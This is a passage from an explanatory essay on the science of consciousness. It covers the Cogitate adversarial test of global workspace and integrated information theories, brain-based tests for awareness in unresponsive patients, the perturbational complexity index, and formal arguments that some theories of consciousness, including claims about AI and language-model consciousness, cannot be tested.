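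Participants watched for particular images, such as one face and one object, while letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task. In other blocks the roles were reversed. Many of the main analyses used the irrelevant images, to reduce the influence of brain activity caused by the task. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of these images too. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

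| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity carry information about the image? | The prefrontal cortex carries it | The back of the brain carries the most, and prefrontal data add nothing | Both areas carried the type of image. Only the back clearly carried its orientation, and prefrontal data added nothing |
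| What happens while the image stays on? | Prefrontal bursts when it appears and when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal bursts when it appeared, almost none when it vanished. Some activity at the back lasted, but information about orientation faded |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal cortex briefly links with areas specialised for faces or objects | Areas at the back stay linked throughout | The planned measure supported neither. An exploratory one found brief links, including with the prefrontal cortex |

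The missing second burst is the most serious problem for workspace theory. The theory predicts one burst of activity when an image appears and another when it vanishes, because the person then starts to experience a blank screen, which should cause a new broadcast. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts in the main analysis. The same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

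*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* defends workspace theory by stressing the predictions that succeeded. Ignition followed the appearance of an image in the expected time window, regardless of how long the image lasted. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain how the workspace registers that the image has gone.

The main problem for integrated information theory is the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain. Its supporters reply that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. Ferrante and colleagues accept that the coverage was sparse. The suggestion about frequencies may be right, but it is a new prediction and needs its own test. According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*,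 many experts also signed an open letter in 2023 arguing that the theory was not even scientific.

The experiment tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain, not the theory's central idea. If the prefrontal cortex turns out not to broadcast everything people experience, workspace theorists could propose that other areas do. All the images were clearly visible, so the experiment could show that a supposedly necessary process was missing during an experience. It could not show that the lasting activity at the back of the brain makes an image conscious, because the same activity might also occur when someone fails to see the image.

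Other collaborations are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record many individual nerve cells in animals, which they can rarely do in people, but the animals cannot say what they see. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares integrated information theory with accounts on which the brain continually predicts its sensory input, as part of another collaboration. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes recordings that the Cogitate team has released for others to analyse.

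### Patients who cannot answer

After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes but show only reflexes, which doctors call a vegetative state. Others are in a minimally conscious state, with occasional signs of awareness such as following an object with their eyes. A patient who cannot move might still be conscious, so researchers have looked for responses in brain activity. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes a test in which researchers ask a patient in a scanner to imagine playing tennis or visiting their home, then check whether the patient's brain activity changes as it does in healthy volunteers.

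*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 patients at six centres. Each patient had functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) responded in at least one brain test. Just under half of these 60 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state.

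The tests also missed most patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside. Only 43 of these 112 patients (38%) passed a brain test. The tests require several minutes of concentration, which may be too much for someone with a brain injury. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

MRI and EEG results also hardly agreed with each other, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Patients' alertness varies, which could explain some of the disagreement, but these methods fall far short of the mutual agreement that made thermometers trustworthy.

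Some positive results may also be false. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) recreated ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings of patients who had received no command (*False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*). Seven analyses gave positive results for at most 6.9% of patients, but the other three did so for 14% to 23%.

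If Bodien and colleagues' tests had a false-positive rate of 5%, chance would account for about 12 of the 60 patients who tested positive. A rate of 23% would account for about 55. Nobody knows the true rate, because the centres used a mixture of MRI and EEG methods. At least one of the faulty analyses, which had treated related measurements as independent, has been corrected. The corrected version gave false positives for only 0.8% of new patients and still detected imagined movement in 93% of sessions with stroke patients.

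A genuine positive result is strong evidence of consciousness, since we know of no one who can follow such an instruction for minutes without being conscious. But the test can detect consciousness only in patients who hear the instruction, understand it and choose to cooperate.

### The perturbational complexity index

In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, Casali, Gosseries and colleagues introduced a measure that does not require the patient to do anything. A magnetic coil on the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. Researchers estimate where in the cortex the response occurred. They then make a grid of places and moments, usually covering 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse, and enter 1 wherever there was significant activity and 0 elsewhere.

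A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, then counts the distinct patterns in the grid. The perturbational complexity index is

PCI = (*c* × log₂*L*) / (*L* × *H*)

where *c* is the number of distinct patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the grid, and *H* corrects for the proportion of 1s. (*H* equals 1 when half the entries are 1s and is smaller otherwise.) If the pulse sets off the same slow wave everywhere, the grid compresses easily and the index is low. The index is high when the response spreads widely but differs from place to place.

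*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) sought a cutoff by measuring the index in 150 people who could report, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, dreaming, or under ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive but hallucinating. Others were in dreamless sleep or under different anaesthetics. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error.

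The team then applied this cutoff to patients who could not communicate, and classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state as conscious. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) used the same cutoff on a new group. The index exceeded the cutoff in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 in a vegetative state.

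The team chose the cutoff to fit the first 150 people, so the index's perfect accuracy on them is weaker evidence than the high scores in minimally conscious patients, for whom the cutoff was already fixed. Even those scores show only that the index agrees with signs of consciousness that doctors can see. Doctors most need the index for the vegetative patients with high scores, but nobody can easily check whether it is right about them.

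### From clear cases to unclear ones

The best reason to trust the index in these patients is that it tracks experience in very different conditions. *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness* points out that the index stays high in dreaming sleep and under ketamine, when people do not respond. It therefore measures more than wakefulness or the ability to react. Unresponsive patients also have human brains, so applying the index to them is a fairly small extrapolation.

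Even the clear cases rely on memory, because people can report a dream only after waking. Someone who remembers nothing may have had no experience or may have forgotten it. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, researchers repeatedly woke people from propofol sedation to test whether measures of complexity could detect dreams. Casarotto and colleagues had used propofol as one of the drugs that represented unconsciousness when they set the cutoff.

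Patients' later outcomes can provide a partial check. Sinitsyn and colleagues had follow-up data on three of their four vegetative patients with high scores. After six months, one had become minimally conscious and the other two had not improved. A patient who recovers enough to describe the earlier period would provide better evidence, but many forget it and others never recover.

*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that a version of the index also falls sharply in rats under anaesthesia. This shows that anaesthetics disrupt rat brains much as they disrupt ours. To conclude that the index detects experience in rats, researchers have to assume that awake rats are conscious, because rats, unlike people, cannot report their experience.

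Some researchers look instead for abilities that seem to require consciousness in humans. In trace conditioning, for instance, a tone sounds and, after a short silence, a puff of air hits the eye. People who learn to blink in time have often noticed that the puff follows the tone, so an animal that learns this might be conscious too. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), recommends a forthcoming paper by Michel to anyone tempted by this argument. Even if people need consciousness to learn something, another kind of brain might learn it without consciousness.

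Experiments have narrowed down which processes accompany experiences that people can report, but they cannot easily isolate what else those experiences require. Gamez, in *Physical Theories of Consciousness*, takes the normal adult human brain as the only system we can confidently use as a standard. Its nerve cells always fire in the presence of blood, so even if a certain pattern of firing always accompanies an experience, ordinary experiments cannot show whether the pattern is enough or whether haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, is also necessary. Gamez proposes ignoring such constant ingredients, but admits that this goes beyond the evidence. The assumption makes little difference for hospital patients, whose brains also contain blood, but anyone who attributes experience to the same pattern in silicon has to rely on it.

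## Formal arguments that some theories of consciousness cannot be tested

Since 2019, several researchers have argued that experiments on consciousness face limits far beyond the problem of constant ingredients such as blood, and that no experiment could properly test some of the best-known theories.

### Comparing two verdicts

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe what such a test involves. In the experiment with the briefly shown square, researchers collect two kinds of data. They feed the brain recording into the theory, which predicts an experience, and they feed the button press into a detection procedure, which infers one. The trial counts against the theory if

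inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

where *o* is all the data from the trial, inf(*o*) is the inferred experience and pred(*o*) is the set of experiences the theory allows. For example, a theory might say that people see the square only if activity at the back of the brain lasts at least 200 milliseconds. If someone presses "seen" after 50 milliseconds of activity, either the theory or the detection procedure is wrong about that trial.

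Now suppose researchers replace the person with a device that presses the same buttons in response to the same images but contains nothing like the back of a brain. They infer the same experiences as before, because they go by the buttons, but the theory now predicts no experience. Its predictions must therefore conflict with the researchers' inferences in at least one of the two cases. This is the *substitution argument*. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a suitable replacement exists for every possible report, provided that the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same and the theory doesn't predict the same experience for everything. They conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false before anyone runs an experiment.

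A theorist could try to avoid this problem by tying predictions to reports so tightly that the two can never differ. Behaviourists do this by saying that being conscious just is behaving in certain ways. Their theory then agrees with every conceivable set of results, so no experiment can refute it. Kleiner and Hoel think a good theory needs a looser link between its predictions and people's reports, and they know of no theory that has one.

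Both halves of this dilemma are less damaging than they appear. The proof shows that, for every report, the theory and the detection procedure disagree about at least one possible system. This disagreement makes the theory false only if the procedure is right about that system, and a procedure that works for people may not work for a device. For example, "I'm in pain" is good evidence of pain when it comes from a person but not from a loudspeaker.

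Kleiner and Hoel reject trusting only human reports, arguing that we could then learn nothing from the behaviour of an octopus that seems to be in pain. But weaker evidence can still be useful, and an octopus has much more in common with us than a loudspeaker does. Kleiner and Hoel also point out that researchers might alter the relevant activity in a human brain, perhaps with magnetic pulses, without altering what the person reports. That would be a serious problem for a theory, but researchers would have to do the experiment to find out whether it happens.

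The other half of the dilemma applies to fewer theories than Kleiner and Hoel suggest. They say it arguably applies to global workspace theory, if the theory predicts people's experiences from whatever they are able to report. But the version that the Cogitate team tested can be falsified, because it also predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity, which did not appear.

### Turning a loop into a chain

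Kleiner and Hoel generalised an argument that Doerig, Schurger and colleagues published in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019). The earlier argument is directed against theories that identify consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another. These include integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which holds that people see something consciously when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones.

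A network of two units, A and B, illustrates the idea. Each unit is either 0 or 1, and at every step each takes on the other's previous state. The input is the pair of starting states, and the output is the state of A after three steps.

| Start (A, B) | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
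| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

This network is *recurrent*, because A affects B and B affects A. To unfold it, we build a new network of four pairs of units, where each pair copies the previous one with the two states swapped. The table also describes the new network, if we read its first four columns as the states of the four pairs. But the new network is *feedforward*, because signals travel only from earlier pairs to later ones.

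Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a number called Φ (phi). Roughly, to calculate Φ, we consider each way of dividing a system in two and work out how much would change if one part stopped affecting the other. The smallest such change sets the value of Φ. In the first network, stopping A from affecting B would change what B does, so Φ is above zero. In the second, the last pair never affects the earlier ones, so stopping it from affecting them would change nothing, and Φ is zero. Someone who could only set the inputs and read the output could not tell the networks apart, yet according to the theory the first is very slightly conscious and the second is not conscious at all.

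*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that the same method works for a broad class of networks. If the original network has *n* units and runs for *T* steps, a feedforward network with *n*(*T* + 1) units and a Φ of zero can match it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) shows how much Φ can differ in larger networks, with an example of 0.48 for a mostly feedforward network and 11,452 for a highly recurrent one.

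The match holds only for the chosen number of steps. Running the small network for a fourth step would require another pair of units, and unfolding one minute of brain activity in one-millisecond steps would require 60,001 copies of every nerve cell. *Time consciousness* points out that unfolding also treats time as a series of separate moments. Doerig and colleagues accept that nobody will ever build an unfolded brain. They say their argument needs only the mathematical fact that such systems are possible, and that a feedforward network can approximate any pattern of inputs and outputs as closely as one likes.

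Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rely on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward one with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between brain and consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

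Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like integrated information theory are either false or outside science. They are false if an unfolded system can be conscious, and outside science if their defenders insist that it cannot, because nothing observable supports that claim.

In a less extreme case, they imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent brain areas that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says that the rain sounds lovely. A defender of these theories has to say that the patient's experience of sound has changed, even though the patient speaks and behaves exactly as before.

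They also show how to raise Φ without affecting behaviour, by adding a highly recurrent device to a feedforward network, followed by a second feedforward network that undoes the device's changes to the signal. With the right device, a system could report seeing a cat when, according to integrated information theory, it is smelling ham.

An unfolded brain is wired completely differently from a conscious person's brain, so it is not a zombie in the philosophers' sense. A physicalist can therefore consistently say that it has no experience.

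### Looking inside the system

Defenders of integrated information theory can reject the fourth premise. If researchers may use data about the brain as well as reports, they can tell an unfolded system from a human by looking inside. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published defence of the theory on the grounds that we may use what we know about human brains when we judge whether a human or a sealed box is conscious.

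This is a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity. Each of us knows from experience that we are conscious, and other people are built much like us, while an unfolded brain would not be. That gives us a reason, independent of integrated information theory, to trust other people's reports more than an unfolded brain's. But it doesn't support that theory in particular. An unfolded brain lacks loops, contains vastly more units than a human brain, and isn't made of living cells, and we can't determine from similarity to ourselves which of these differences matters. People who think an unfolded brain would be conscious are also extrapolating from their own case, and no experiment could check their conclusion either.

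Complex responses to magnetic pulses accompany consciousness in human brains, but this evidence doesn't settle the matter. Doerig and colleagues expect the same pattern for a different reason. Loops let a brain do more with fewer cells, which matters because the brain has to fit inside a skull, so loops may accompany consciousness in humans without being what consciousness is.

Doerig and colleagues think that functionalist theories, which identify consciousness with what a system does, escape their argument. A feedforward network can broadcast information by copying it from layer to layer so that other processes can read it at any point. Global workspace theory, for instance, could therefore count both the original network and its unfolded feedforward version as conscious.

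However, broadcasting is itself an internal process. A *lookup table*, a list that pairs every possible input with an output, could give the same answers without broadcasting anything. If the unfolding argument works, a similar argument with a lookup table seems to work against workspace theory. According to *When philosophical nuance matters*, people who use the unfolding argument consider function only at a coarse level. At a finer level, having parts that affect one another could also count as a function.

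Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that a broad class of functionalist theories is immune to this argument because no suitable replacement exists for the systems they cover. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, replies that this defense works only if a theory's predictions always change with the system's inputs and outputs, which makes the theory impossible to refute. So a functionalist who wants a testable theory has to make claims about what happens inside the system, and then needs a reason, as other theorists do, to distrust the reports of a hypothetical replacement.

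### If experience leaves physics unchanged

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, reach a more sweeping conclusion without using replacement systems. They make three assumptions:

1. The theories in question leave physics alone. Every physical event that such a theory mentions is one that natural science, now or in the future, explains, predicts or otherwise determines, and the theory changes nothing about it.
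2. Each theory has implications about which results an experiment could produce.
3. Researchers have to store or transmit their results, and physical events determine what the stored data are. On a hard disk, for example, the data depend on the direction in which tiny regions are magnetised.

Kleiner and Hartmann call the first assumption the *closure of the physical*. It follows from the causal closure that philosophers discuss, but it concerns only which physical events happen, not what causes them. It also allows for chance, in which case physics determines a range of possible results.

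Two theories of consciousness that meet these conditions allow the same physical events in every experiment, including the magnetisation of the disk. They therefore allow exactly the same data, so no experiment can distinguish them. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that closure is "unscientific" and that researchers should give it up.

Whether a view escapes Kleiner and Hartmann's argument depends on whether it implies any change in physical events. They do not discuss panpsychism, but their conditions determine which versions of it escape.

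| View | Does it change physical events? | Does it escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism, including functionalism, identity theory and illusionism | No | No |
| Epiphenomenalism | No | No |
| Saad's delegatory dualism | No, only what causes them | No |
| Dualism in which experience moves ions off their predicted paths | Yes | Yes |
| Panpsychism in which charge is a form of experience | No | No |
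| Panpsychism in which whole brains have extra powers | Yes | Yes |

The views that escape these arguments all conflict with the Core Theory, so they can be tested, but a great deal of evidence counts against them. The same is true of Chalmers and McQueen's model of collapse, which Kleiner and Hartmann give as an example of a theory that changes how physical states develop.

The Cogitate results do not contradict the theorem. Researchers found evidence against some predictions of both theories, but those predictions were about physical events, such as bursts of activity in the prefrontal cortex. The theorem applies to theories that agree about every physical event and disagree only about which events are experiences.

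For example, one theorist might identify the experience of a square with activity at the back of the brain, and another with activity at the front. On one trial, only the back might be active when the person presses "seen". If both theorists accept that people who press "seen" have had the experience, the trial favours the first theory. But the second theorist can accept every recorded fact about the trial and still save the theory by saying that the person pressed the button without having the experience.

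Researchers can use experiments to decide between theories once both sides agree on a detection procedure, as rivals try to do in adversarial collaborations. Kleiner and Hartmann show that someone can accept all the recorded data and still reject the procedure. This limit is important, but it doesn't make closure unscientific, let alone false. The physical world might be closed even if that makes consciousness harder to study.

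Physicalists can also reply that experience is relevant to the data, since they think it is part of the process that produces reports. But this reply doesn't help two physicalists settle a disagreement about which brain process the experience is.

### Is integrated information theory unscientific?

More than 100 academics signed a 2023 open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They also denied that it is a leading theory and said it had received more media attention than it deserved (Medical Xpress, 2023). The theory notoriously implies that an inactive grid of computer circuits has some degree of consciousness. An article in The Conversation described the dispute as unprecedented in the field and warned of lasting damage.

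The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), including Doerig, argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that the theory is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assessed the charge of pseudoscience in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and tried to draw positive lessons from the dispute.

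The charge of untestability fits only some of integrated information theory's claims. The Cogitate team tested its prediction of sustained synchrony, but nobody could use reports to test its claim that an unfolded brain has no experience. Scientists often accept what a successful theory implies about places they can't observe. Physicists take general relativity's description of the inside of a black hole seriously, for example, because the theory has passed so many tests elsewhere. Integrated information theory doesn't yet have a comparable record. Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem also applies to its main rivals, though, so it is hard to see why that kind of untestability should count against this theory alone.

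Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) object in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that the theory makes experience epiphenomenal, so that we cannot trust what people say about it. Yet the theory starts from axioms about what every experience is like, and Herzog and colleagues think those axioms rest on such reports. Its defenders could appeal to acquaintance, as Chalmers does. That may justify the axioms to each person privately, but researchers still need reports to find out whether anyone else's experience fits them.

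### Computer chips and language models

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, apply similar reasoning to computers. Manufacturers check that processors do exactly what their design specifies, and error correction suppresses deviations. If consciousness makes a system behave differently from what physics alone would predict, these checks and corrections prevent it from affecting the chip, so Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that AI systems running on such chips are not conscious. The weakest premise is that consciousness has this kind of effect. They say that physicalists can accept it, since it concerns what consciousness does and not what it is. But their formal definition requires a conscious system to depart from the underlying physical theory's predictions, and most physicalists deny that brains do so. If experience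 is one of the processes that physics already describes, a working chip might have it. The argument therefore matters mainly to interactionists and strong emergentists.

Hoel's 2025 argument that language models are not conscious begins with a lookup table that gives the same outputs as the model. Hoel argues that only a theory based purely on behaviour could count the table as conscious, and that such a theory would be untestable. The substitution argument would rule out a theory that counted the model as conscious but not the table, because researchers would judge both by the same outputs. The argument may not apply to humans, because they learn continually, while a standard model's internal connections stay fixed once it is in use. The weakest premise is that an untestable theory of consciousness must be false. Hoel acknowledges that, without it, the argument shows only that no testable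 theory could count these models as conscious. jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that the argument also assumes that illusionism and interactionist dualism are false. julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, rejects the claim about lookup tables. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, concedes that adding even minimal continual learning to a model would invalidate the 2025 proof, and proposes designing AI systems that as few theories as possible could count as conscious.
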